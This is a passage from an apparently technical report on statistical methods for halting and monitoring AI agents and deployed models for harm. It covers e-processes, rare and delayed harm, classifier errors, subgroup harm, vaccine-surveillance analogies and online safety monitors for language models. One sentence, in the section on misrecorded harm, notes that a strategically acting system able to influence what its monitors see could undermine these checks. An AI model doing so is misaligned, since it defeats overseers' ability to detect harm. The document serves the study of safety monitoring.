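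A compromise is to limit the share of halts that are false. Suppose ten of 100 runs are harmful and the rules halt them all. With an alpha of 5% per run, the 90 healthy runs add 4.5 false halts, so almost a third of all halts are false. The e-BH method can keep the expected share at or below 5%, even if the runs are related. At a scheduled review of 100 runs, it finds the largest $k$ for which $k$ runs each have an e-value of at least $2{,}000/k$, then halts those runs. If ten runs have e-values above 200, it halts all ten.

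Related work has applied both approaches to a series of changes in one system. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) test whether each proposed change improves an AI system before adopting it. They cap at alpha the total chance of ever adopting a change that does not help, and give the $k$th test a share $1/[k(k+1)]$ of that alpha. These shares never add up to more than one, however many tests follow. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given everything that came before.

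In a small numerical problem, adopting changes after only a quick check led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated sequences. The full method adopted no such changes but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change separately at 5% also adopted none and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the full method, so this experiment does not show a benefit from sharing alpha across tests. The method's main drawback is that its power declines as later tests are allotted less alpha. In another simulation, the chance of detecting a modest improvement was 29% at an alpha of 5%, but 5% at the level allotted to the tenth test. The paper includes RL examples but does not count them as certified improvements.

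*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this method in a larger system that modifies its own tools and a small part of the model. Wu and colleagues note that the combined system has not been proved safe, even though its statistical components have guarantees.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method that instead limits the expected share of adopted changes that make an agent unacceptably worse. The more changes the agent has adopted, the less evidence the next one needs, because one mistake then makes up a smaller share of the total. The agents in the experiments changed their prompts and tools but not their underlying models. When they adopted every change that scored higher on a validation set, an average of 45.59% of the adopted changes were inferior. The method reduced this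 to 2.78% and achieved larger final improvements than the stricter statistical methods in the comparison.

In these papers, the more serious mistake is adopting a bad change, so strict error control protects users. In a halting rule, alpha limits the chance of a needless stop, so strict control across many runs leaves users exposed to harm for longer. A company that uses the same mathematics for halting therefore has to put stopping harm quickly ahead of avoiding needless stops.

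Over a long series of runs, the tolerated harm rate can also rise without any single test detecting it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software in which a series of updates, each only slightly worse than the last, added up to a serious decline, known as bio-creep. Similarly, if each generation of agents is allowed to do up to 10% more harm than the one before, and its record becomes the next reference curve, the tolerated rate could rise 2.6-fold in ten generations. Developers can prevent this by comparing every generation with the original curve and changing that curve only for reasons unrelated to the latest results.

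## Rare, delayed, misrecorded and unevenly spread harm

The rules so far assume that the record of harm is accurate and complete. If it isn't, even a correctly calibrated rule can lead to the wrong decision. Some harms are too rare to have appeared yet, and others are detected late. A classifier may mislabel episodes, and an average can hide harm to a small group.

### What a clean record proves

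Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without harm. To find a 95% upper bound on its harm rate, look for the rate $p$ at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By this rule, known as the rule of three, the bound after 3,000 clean episodes is about 1 in 1,000, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean episodes. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had never had a disastrous complication in a procedure. After a clean test, the bound still allows about three harms in the next run of the same length. If the hospital agent does no harm in 10,000 simulated episodes, it could still do harm about 30 times in a training run of 100,000.

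Unlike an ordinary 5% test, the rule of three needs no correction for repeated checks. If the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, the rule's upper bound can be too low only if the first 3,000 episodes are all harmless, which has a 5% chance however often the team checks. That 5% limit no longer holds if the team restarts the count after each harm without changing the agent. An agent with the same harm rate will eventually complete 3,000 harmless episodes in a row, on average after about 19,000 episodes and 19 harms.

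The episodes also have to be independent and similar to those the agent will meet later. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. No harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, gives a bound of 1 in 174. But prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. With ten prompts to a template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the 520 carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The bound may not apply to real users' requests if they differ from the test prompts. In a training run, the bound applies to the average of all the policies so far, so the current policy could be worse.

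How long a record developers need depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who is unsure whether a model's harm rate is at some worrying level or half that, and who thinks a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. If both rates start out equally likely, a record with no harm has to make the lower rate 100 times as likely as the higher one. That takes 915 trials when the worrying level is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

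The choice of prior matters a great deal when no harm has been observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) points out that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 3,000 episodes without harm, a uniform prior gives an average harm rate of about 1 in 3,000, while another common choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives half that. The paper also warns that using a 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions later. For instance, a hospital might keep an old system with a known harm rate of 0.5% because a new one, with 300 episodes without harm, has an upper bound of 1%, even though the new system's average rate under a uniform prior is only 0.33%.

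### Why one catastrophe should stop a run

Suppose the hospital team tolerates a rate of one disconnected bedside monitor per million episodes, and runs a likelihood-ratio test against an alternative of two per million. Each disconnection at most doubles the evidence for the higher rate, so the test needs at least five disconnections to reach its threshold of 20.

The main reason to halt at the first catastrophe is therefore that another could kill someone, whereas a needless halt wastes some computing time. After one catastrophe in 10,000 episodes, a uniform prior gives a 75% chance of at least one more in the next 10,000. Investigators can also examine a single event to find out which command caused it and whether it could happen again, which they couldn't learn from a count. The rule would cause few false alarms. At a true rate of one in a million, a run of 50,000 episodes has only about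 a 5% chance of any disconnection.

Halting at the first catastrophe cannot prevent that catastrophe. If each episode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, a run of 100,000 episodes has a 63% chance of at least one, yet the agent would pass a preliminary test of 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe 90% of the time. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

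### What near misses add

A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Suppose that in 10,000 episodes the agent issues 50 commands that would disconnect a monitor, and a filter on the hospital network blocks them all.

These near misses do not improve the bound on disconnections. By the rule of three, the filter could let through up to 3 in 50 dangerous commands, or 6%. Since the agent issues a dangerous command in 0.5% of episodes, the bound on disconnections is 6% of 0.5%, or 3 in 10,000. That is the same bound as for 10,000 clean episodes with no near misses. In general, $k$ near misses in $n$ episodes give a bound of $(k/n)\times(3/k) = 3/n$.

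Near misses become useful when the team can test the last safeguard separately. If engineers send the filter 3,000 dangerous commands and it blocks every one, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Taking the 0.5% as exact, the bound on disconnections falls from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 200,000. Multiplying bounds is cautious because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes, the pessimism compounds. For example, two bounds of 1 in 1,000, each from 3,000 clean tests, multiply to one in a million. A system whose true failure rate exceeded one in a million would have at most a 0.25% chance of passing both sets of tests. These calculations assume that the two failures are independent, but an attack that tricks the agent into sending the command might also disable the filter.

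Near misses are also common enough to monitor with an ordinary sequential test, which can detect a rise in dangerous commands before one gets through. A fall in near misses is harder to interpret, because the agent may have become safer or may have learned a form of the command that the filter does not recognize.

Near-miss counts cover only dangers that someone thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure not seen before. It uses a betting test like those above, in which the bettor wagers that this chance is below some level, loses money whenever a new type appears, and gains a little whenever none does. In an experiment on coding-agent records containing 538 types of failure, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average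 to show with 95% confidence that the chance was below 10%. The proof relies on the chance never rising, since each discovery leaves fewer types to find. An update to the policy can introduce new types, so the method suits a saved copy of an agent better than one still in training.

### Harm that comes to light late

Suppose the hospital agent handles 200 attacks a day, and staff take five days to determine whether an attack led to a nurse losing access, so 1,000 attacks await review at any moment. The agent's true harm rate is 3%, and the team uses the earlier e-process with a limit of 1% and an alternative of 3%. The figures below are calculated for this invented case.

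| Handling of unreviewed episodes | Episodes before the halt | Harmful episodes by then |
|---|---|---|
| Review is immediate | 260 | 8 |
| Leave them out until reviewed | 1,260 | 38 |
| Count them as harmless until reviewed | 2,800 | 84 |
| Leave them out, and allow at most 200 at a time | 460 | 14 |

If the team leaves out unreviewed episodes, the test requires the same evidence as before, but that evidence arrives 1,000 episodes late. The delay causes 30 additional harms here, which is the harm rate times the number of episodes in the queue.

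Counting unreviewed episodes as harmless is worse. By episode 1,260, staff have confirmed about eight harmful episodes, a rate of 0.6%, which is well below the limit. The first 1,000 episodes all enter the test as harmless, which lowers the evidence, and later episodes have to make up that loss before the evidence can reach 20. This mistake happens automatically when a database records only confirmed incidents. It never causes extra false alarms, so a team that checks only its false-alarm rate will not notice it.

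If staff clear the obviously harmless episodes first and set the difficult ones aside, the reviewed episodes will look safer than the full record. The team can avoid this by updating the test in the order the episodes took place. When harm surfaces gradually, the team can also partly count each episode according to how much time has elapsed, as some trials do for patients still under observation.

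The most dependable remedy is to cap the queue, as in the last row of the table, but the cap slows the agent. With 200 places in the queue and a five-day review, the agent can handle only 40 attacks a day.

In some fields a cap this tight would be impractical. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes delays of days or weeks before a bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent, and of months or years before some clinical outcomes are known. In the meantime, organizations often watch for changes in a system's inputs. In Solozobov's simulations with about 590,000 card transactions, a combination of such signals detected every shift in the inputs but missed changes that made the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

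A change in inputs may also be harmless. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, tested a model that predicted incomes in California on people from Washington, DC, and South Dakota. Data from the two places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington, DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses inputs only to decide when to collect more labels, and raises an alarm based only on the labels.

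Harm can also go unnoticed when reviewers check only a sample of episodes. If they check every hundredth episode, a change just after one check goes unseen for 99 episodes. Cao proves that if a rule chooses what to check using only the labels from past checks, it cannot avoid a worst-case wait of roughly this length, on top of the time needed to gather evidence. Letting the inputs trigger extra checks can avoid the wait if the harmful change also alters the inputs. But in Cao's experiments, harmless shifts in the inputs led this method to request almost every label.

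### Harm that a classifier misrecords

Developers often use a classifier, a program that sorts episodes into harmful and harmless, because people cannot read every log. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, the classifier catches 80% of harmful episodes, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 episodes, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
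| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

About 93% of the flags are false. If the hospital team used raw flags in its schedule of five looks, it would probably halt the agent for exceeding the 1% limit, although the agent's true rate is a tenth of that. Missed harms can make an unsafe agent look acceptable. If the classifier had no false positives and caught 80% of harms, an agent with a true rate of 1.2% would have a recorded rate of 0.96%, which is below the limit.

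False flags also make changes in the harm rate harder to detect. If the harm rate doubles to 0.2%, the number of flags rises by only 7%. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would need about 110,000 episodes to detect the doubling from flags, compared with about 10,000 from perfect labels.

If the classifier's error rates are known, the team can work backwards from the share of episodes flagged, $f$. With a catch rate $v$ and a false-positive rate $u$, the harm rate is

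$$p = \frac{f-u}{v-u} = \frac{0.01079-0.01}{0.8-0.01} = 0.001.$$

When harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can badly distort the estimated harm rate. If the false-positive rate has drifted from 1% to 1.1% without anyone noticing, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.23%, more than double the true rate. Drift is likely during training because the policy keeps changing.

Audits are safer because they measure the classifier's errors during the run. Checking all 1,079 flags removes the false ones but leaves the 20 harms the classifier missed, about one in every 5,000 unflagged episodes. A random check of 1,000 unflagged episodes has an 82% chance of finding none of them. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with harm in up to 0.3% of unflagged episodes, three times the agent's actual harm rate.

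A better plan is to check every flagged case and a random one in 20 of the others, counting each harm found in the second group as 20 harms. On average, the team would confirm 80 flagged harms and find one unflagged harm, for a total of $80 + 20 = 100$, the correct number. The weighting works for any catch rate, even one that changes during the run. This plan takes about 6,000 reviews instead of 100,000, but the total is less precise, with a standard deviation of about 22 instead of 10. The team can use the weighted counts directly in the e-process for costs, because the counts are never negative and their expected value equals the true harm rate.

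Li and colleagues use a related correction, a form of prediction-powered inference, in their tests for new types of failure. It reduced the average number of human-quality labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, where sessions are easy to run, but in a run that affects real people, almost three times as many episodes could mean almost three times as much harm before a decision. A second method, which used a true label whenever the classifier's confidence was low, needed more labels and more sessions than labelling everything.

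Every harmful episode must have some chance of being audited, or the correction will permanently miss that kind of harm. The auditors must also judge correctly, which is harder when the damage does not appear in the log. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) points out that inferring safety from passed tests assumes that the system does not act strategically. A system that can influence what its monitors see may therefore undermine any of these corrections.

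### Harm to a small group

An accurate count of harm can still mislead if it combines people who face different risks. Suppose the hospital agent does harm in 0.8% of daytime episodes and 2.8% of night-time episodes, and a tenth of all episodes happen at night. Its overall rate is 1%, which is the tolerated limit, so it passes a test of the overall rate even though night staff face almost three times that limit.

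*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials of 2,000 people in which the treatment harmed a minority and had no effect on anyone else. Each trial had one interim check, at the halfway point. When the minority was 10% of participants, an O'Brien-Fleming test stopped the trial less than 20% of the time, even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome.

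The reason is that averaging over all participants dilutes the harm. An effect of one standard deviation in a tenth of participants averages to 0.1 standard deviations across everyone. With 500 people in each arm at the halfway look, the expected $Z$ is about 1.6, below the paper's boundary of 2.37 for such a look. Testing the minority alone would leave only 50 people in each arm but give an expected $Z$ of 5. In general, if a share $q$ of participants suffers all the harm, the expected $Z$ from testing everyone is about $\sqrt{q}$ times the expected $Z$ from testing the harmed group alone.

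If the team knows which groups to watch, it can test each one separately. For the hospital agent, an e-process on night-time episodes alone, with an alternative of 3%, would reach the threshold of 20 after about 275 night-time episodes, or 2,750 episodes in all. If the team watched ten groups and divided alpha equally, the threshold would be 200 and the test would need about 485 night-time episodes. *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior* (2026) describes a trial design that can stop enrolling one group while the others continue.

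Often nobody knows in advance who is at risk. For these cases Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH, which searches for the harmed group and tests for harm at the same look:

1. A machine-learning model predicts the treatment's effect on each participant from recorded characteristics, such as age, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The model leaves out that participant's own outcome. Otherwise, someone who did badly by chance would seem to belong to a harmed group.
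2. Each participant receives a weight between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the treatment harms people like them:
$$w = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\delta-\hat\tau}{\hat\sigma}\right).$$
Here $\hat\tau$ is the predicted harm, $\hat\sigma$ its standard error, and $\delta$ the smallest harm that the investigators care about.
3. An ordinary stopping test, such as O'Brien-Fleming, compares the treated and untreated participants, with each person counting in proportion to their weight.

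For example, suppose $\delta$ is 0.1. A person with a predicted harm of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 has a weight of 0.98. A person with a predicted harm of zero and the same standard error has a weight of 0.31, which falls to 0.02 when more data reduce the standard error to 0.05. As the trial grows, the weighted test therefore becomes more like a test of the harmed group alone.

In simulations with 4,000 participants and three looks at the data, where the treatment harmed 12.5% of participants, CLASH stopped trials much more often than the ordinary tests did. For large effects, it did as well as a test that was given the harmed group from the start. When the treatment harmed no one, CLASH stopped no more trials than the ordinary tests did.

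Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to a company's experiment with a software update, which covered 500,000 people in eight regions. The update clearly worsened the experience in one region, slightly worsened it in three and improved it in two. With a check after every 20,000 people, CLASH stopped at 40,000, as did a test of the worst-affected region alone. The ordinary test stopped at 60,000. When they shuffled the data 1,000 times, CLASH stopped at the same check as the single-region test in 62.6% of cases.

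CLASH needs a lot of data. In the simulations it still helped with 400 participants, but with 200 neither it nor the ordinary test was likely to stop the trial, because an interim analysis might include only 10 to 20 people from the harmed group. It still worked with 100 recorded characteristics but performed poorly with 500. In smaller samples from the software data, where 29% of users were in the harmed region, it clearly outperformed the ordinary test only with 40,000 or more people. Its limit on false alarms also relies on large samples, so it is least certain early in a trial. CLASH compares treated people with untreated ones, so an RL developer would need a control arm.

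A later paper, *GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026), allows continuous checks by adding each new observation to a single running total, with a weight based on predictions from earlier observations. Testing can start only after a minimum sample, which the paper sets at 250 in simulations and 2,000 for data from a French employment trial. The method was the only one in the comparison with consistently high power by 10,000 observations. However, an alarm means only that some group differs from the expected value, so a group that benefits can also trigger it.

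The hospital team could get a similar result from its e-process, without a control arm or a minimum sample, by varying the stake with details such as the time of day. The team could train a model on earlier episodes, bet nothing where the predicted harm rate is below 1%, and bet more where it is higher. The usual cap on false alarms still holds if the true rate is at most 1% in every group. The team would not have to divide alpha among groups, but the test would be slow to detect harm until the model had identified the group with the high rate.

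Sometimes the only record of harm is a list of complaints. For such cases, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to test whether a group's share of incident reports is much larger than its share of the people exposed. The team applied the tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Among 29 overlapping groups defined by age and sex, the tests first flagged men aged 18 to 29, after between 34 and 111 reports depending on the test and the threshold. They would have flagged this group before researchers established the risk to young men, but Dai, Gradu and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for.

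Some groups may be more likely than others to report the harm they experience. Dai and colleagues show how to allow for this if someone can put an upper limit on the difference. For example, if a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average, its risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average. No one can check from the reports alone whether 1.25 is the right limit.

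## Monitoring deployed models for rising harm

A trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a side effect that occurs in one person in 100,000, so health authorities keep monitoring vaccines and drugs after approving them. Monitoring a deployed AI system resembles this surveillance more than it resembles a trial. Health authorities don't assign the treatments at random, they don't know how many people will eventually receive them, and their data often come from records that hospitals and insurers keep for other purposes.

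### Vaccine surveillance

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organizations, began in 1990. In 2005 it adopted rapid cycle analysis, which the review *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* describes as repeatedly testing health records for excess side effects while a new vaccine comes into use. The method's developers planned to test every week and, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, chose the SPRT, which industry already used to monitor production.

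Surveillance now commonly uses the maximized version (MaxSPRT), which needs no choice of harmful rate in advance. If background rates predict $\mu$ cases among vaccinated people and $c$ cases occur, the logarithm of the maximized likelihood ratio is

$$c\ln\frac{c}{\mu} - (c-\mu)$$

when $c$ is greater than $\mu$, and zero otherwise. With 10 cases expected and 20 observed, it is 3.86, so a doubled rate explains the data about 48 times as well as the background rate does.

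This ratio is not an e-process because the test uses the rate that best fits the observed data. Even for a harmless vaccine, the ratio would eventually cross any fixed threshold. Statisticians therefore choose a maximum length for the surveillance and calculate a threshold that keeps alpha at the intended level over that length. The original MaxSPRT compares the ratio with the same threshold at every look. Later versions use a spending function and express the boundary as a number of cases.

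*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly MaxSPRT tests that compared illness rates after vaccination with background rates. Such comparisons can mislead if the background rate is wrong. When the Datalink's developers tried their system on two older vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, the one known to cause more seizures appeared to cause fewer. Recorded seizure rates had changed over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A hospital that installed better logging along with a new AI agent could make the opposite mistake and blame the agent for incidents that the old system would have missed.

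Some studies avoid historical rates by comparing each person with themselves. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example with a risk window of days 1 to 28 after vaccination and a control window of days 29 to 84. The control window is twice as long, so if the vaccine is harmless, a third of the events should fall in the risk window. Suppose the first look is allotted an alpha of 2.5% and there have been four events. With a harmless vaccine, the chance that all four fall in the risk window is $(1/3)^4$, or 1.2%, and the chance that three or more do is 11.1%, so the boundary is four events in the risk window.

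This design suits harms that fade. A bad update to an AI system keeps doing damage until someone removes it, so the weeks after the update would make a poor control window. The weeks before the update, or a group of users who still have the old version, would make a better comparison.

### A signal from records that later changed

Silva and Maro also analyse real surveillance records from nine sites, for a medical product already known to cause the side effect being monitored. At the first look, there were 20 events, 16 of them in the treated group, compared with slightly more than half expected by chance. The boundary was 16, so the test signalled excess harm. This look used 0.0077 of the total alpha of 0.05.

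Several months later, a new extract of the same period's records contained only 19 events, because one in the comparison group had disappeared. The boundary for 19 events was still 16, so the signal stood. If the missing event had been in the treated group, that group's count would have fallen to 15, below the boundary, and the signal would have been a mistake.

Alpha spending assumes that each look adds new data without changing earlier data. Health records break this assumption when doctors revise a diagnosis or auditors correct a claim. In simulations where the product did no harm, the false-alarm rate was about 5% with accurate records. It rose to 18% when three events from the comparison group were wrongly counted in the treated group.

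The proposed remedy is to estimate the largest net error in advance and raise the boundary to allow for it. With an allowance of three events, the false-alarm rate was 4% even when all three errors occurred. When the records were accurate, however, the allowance slowed detection of a doubled risk from an average of 53 events to 78. In the real example, an allowance of one event would have raised the boundary to 17 and delayed the signal beyond the first look.

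The hospital agent's developers could face the same problem if investigators first blame the agent for a lockout and later trace it to the attacker. They could estimate a suitable allowance by counting how many past labels changed on review. But the delay of 25 events is hard to accept if each event is an injury and a false alarm wastes an afternoon's work.

In vaccine surveillance, too, a signal is a reason to investigate. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that, because the samples are small, rapid cycle analysis can usually do little about confounding, meaning other differences between the groups that might explain the result. It recommends following a signal with a large, carefully designed study. An AI developer can often suspend a system during the investigation, which is harder with a vaccine during an epidemic.

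### Comparing current risk with original risk

The usual worry after releasing a machine learning model is that it will encounter data unlike its training data. Many such changes are harmless, so Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test whether the model's errors have increased and ignore changes in the data that don't affect them. Later papers call the method supervised risk monitoring because it needs true labels for at least some cases.

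The monitor gives each case a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one. The risk is the expected loss. Before release, the developers use labelled test data to calculate an upper confidence bound, $U_0$, on the model's original risk. They also choose a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, for how much worse it may become. After release, they keep updating a lower bound, $L_t$, on the average risk so far, and the alarm sounds when

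$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon.$$

If the risk has not risen by more than $\varepsilon$, a false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most the sum of their error probabilities, for example 5% if each is 2.5%. The developers calculate $U_0$ once, so an ordinary confidence bound is enough. They recalculate $L_t$ with every new label, so it has to come from a confidence sequence.

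Because the original risk is uncertain, the alarm can miss increases in harm that exceed the tolerance. If the hospital agent did harm in 100 of 10,000 test episodes, the upper bound on its original rate is about 1.2%, and a tolerance of half a percentage point puts the alarm threshold at 1.7%. If the true original rate was 1%, an agent that now does harm in 1.6% of episodes has exceeded the tolerance but will probably never trigger the alarm. In one of the paper's simulations, uncertainty from 1,000 test cases added about 2.5 percentage points to a tolerance of five. A larger test before release reduces this uncertainty about the original rate, which data collected after release cannot do.

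In experiments on real images, visible changes in the data were a poor guide to harm. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted or crossed by a zigzag line. Only shifting the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerated 10 points, although a person would find those images the easiest to read. Another model classified photographs with three levels of artificial fog. All three levels were easy to see, but only the thickest consistently did enough harm to raise an alarm.

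The method allows the data to keep drifting, provided that the lower bound permits the average to change. Some of the tightest bounds based on betting assume a constant average. In a simulation where the mix changed every 200 cases, a suitable bound consistently detected the rise in average risk.

But that average includes everything since release, so a long safe period hides later harm. If the hospital agent does harm in 1% of its first 10,000 episodes and 3% after that, its average takes another 5,400 episodes to reach the alarm line of 1.7%, and about 160 of those episodes are harmful. Labelling more episodes after release cannot shorten this wait, because the alarm depends on a lower bound that should stay below the true average. A larger test before release would lower the alarm line, but even if the developers knew the original rate exactly, the average would take about 3,300 episodes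 to exceed the tolerated 1.5%.

To get round this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. As with a CUSUM chart, the guarantee is then about the average time to a false alarm, which is at least one divided by each test's error probability. An error probability of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 observations, and a guarantee of 100,000 requires 0.001% in each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem and finds that the expected delay in detection is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

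### Adding machine-made labels

True labels can be expensive, so a team may have only a few. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels made by another model. In each batch, people label a few cases and the model labels all of them. The estimated risk is

$$\hat R = \eta\,\bar m_{\text{unreviewed}} + \left(\bar y_{\text{reviewed}} - \eta\,\bar m_{\text{reviewed}}\right),$$

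where $\bar m$ is the average loss according to the machine-made labels, $\bar y$ is the average according to people, and $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the machine.

Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and an AI judge flags harm in 10% of the hospital agent's unreviewed episodes. Among the reviewed episodes, the judge flags harm in 8% and people find it in 5%. The judge's rate is three percentage points too high on the reviewed episodes, so the estimate is 10% minus 3 points, or 7%. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the reviewed episodes are chosen at random. A good judge reduces the chance variation in the estimate, which can trigger the alarm sooner.

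The method chooses $\eta$ from earlier batches, relying more on the machine judge when its labels have closely tracked the true ones. A bad judge can make the monitor slower than one that uses only true labels, partly because the estimate for a single batch can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range.

The main experiments used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, with a total false-alarm allowance of 25%. In the first experiment, a network classified photographs from the standard CIFAR-10-C collection while the experimenters gradually added noise, and a larger network supplied the extra labels. In the second, a small language model answered questions from five collections covering general knowledge, common sense, social situations and medicine. The experimenters gave it harder questions from step 200.

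| Task | Average risk exceeds tolerance | Alarm with machine-made labels added | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

Machine-made labels shortened the delay by about a fifth on the photographs and an eighth on the questions. With $\eta$ fixed at 1, the weakest judge model tested brought the average alarm on the questions forward only to step 528, while the strongest brought it to step 461. Letting $\eta$ adapt brought these alarms forward to steps 509 and 450. In a separate test on the question task, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. The method also raised earlier alarms in a simulation of a radio receiver whose signal conditions changed.

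If all 16 cases at each step came from real users, the question-answering model would still have handled about 3,500 cases between exceeding the tolerance and triggering the alarm. A developer who wanted a false-alarm limit of 5% would wait even longer. These delays may be acceptable when the harm is a wrong answer to a quiz question, but they would be far too long when the harm is a disconnected bedside monitor.

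### Stopping one answer or the whole system

A language model can also produce a harmful answer even when its average risk is low. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study monitors that check an answer or conversation as it unfolds. A second model, the verifier, gives a safety score at each step, and the simplest monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold.

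The developers set this threshold using past answers that people or another model have labelled safe or unsafe. They count a safe answer as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step. Because the calibration uses the lowest score in each complete answer, it accounts for repeated looks without a spending function. To keep the average false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 99 safe examples, they choose the highest threshold that flags no more than four of them. A stricter version adds a margin so that the limit holds with high probability for the particular set of examples used.

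Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two monitors based on an estimated e-process. At each step, these monitors test whether the scores so far look more like those of past unsafe answers or past safe ones. The first experiment covered solutions to mathematics problems by two language models. One model was right 90% of the time and the other 26%, and wrong solutions counted as "unsafe". The other experiments covered harmful answers to single prompts, from a collection called FineHarm, and longer conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

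The simple thresholds were competitive on false alarms and power. In the mathematics experiment, they caught wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the e-process monitors caught more of them but much later. The thresholds were also faster on harmful content. Their speed advantage may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because each monitor's average covers only the answers it caught, so a monitor that catches extra, difficult cases near the end will appear slower.

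One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit on the weaker mathematics model when the limit was 5% or 10%, probably because Ville's inequality applies to the true likelihood ratio, whereas the monitor had to estimate the ratio from past scores. The hospital agent's test avoids this problem because its developers set both harm rates. An e-process's false-alarm guarantee is not necessarily exact when a learned model supplies part of the calculation.

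The choice of verifier affected power more than the choice of monitor did. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for that task, but stayed below 80% on the conversations, where the verifier was a general safety classifier. On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the answering model's own confidence cut power from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of 30%.

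Developers can instead calibrate a threshold on unsafe examples to limit missed detections, accepting however many false alarms result. This may be the better choice when missing a harm is far worse than interrupting an answer. The e-process monitors in the comparison had no equivalent.

These monitors interrupt only a single answer, so a false alarm does little harm. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will interrupt about 500 of every 10,000 safe answers a service gives in a day. If the company shut down the entire service at the first alarm, it would do so within minutes of opening. It would also be hard to calibrate a threshold for the whole service in the same way. With a 5% limit, the method needs at least 19 comparable safe deployments, even if it flags none of them, and few companies have records of that many.

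Opoku and Banahene also assess risk one task at a time, but they score an agent's entire run, including the documents it retrieves and the tools it uses. When the risk score is too high, the agent can retrieve again, use a safer tool or hand the task to a person. Their basic guarantee requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, but a change in the agent between runs violates the assumption.

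Blocking individual actions can also hide a reason to halt the whole system. Suppose a monitor blocks 80% of harmful actions and the developers tolerate harm to users in 1% of episodes. If they test only the harm that reaches users, they will not notice the agent getting worse until it attempts harm in 5% of episodes. They should therefore also test the attempts that the monitor blocks.

### Weighing the costs of stopping and continuing

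All of these methods first limit false alarms, then maximize power within that limit. Companies that run thousands of online experiments have reason to object, because the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system developed at Amazon that has no fixed alpha. At the end of each week, it recommends continuing an experiment, stopping and launching the new feature, or stopping without launching it.

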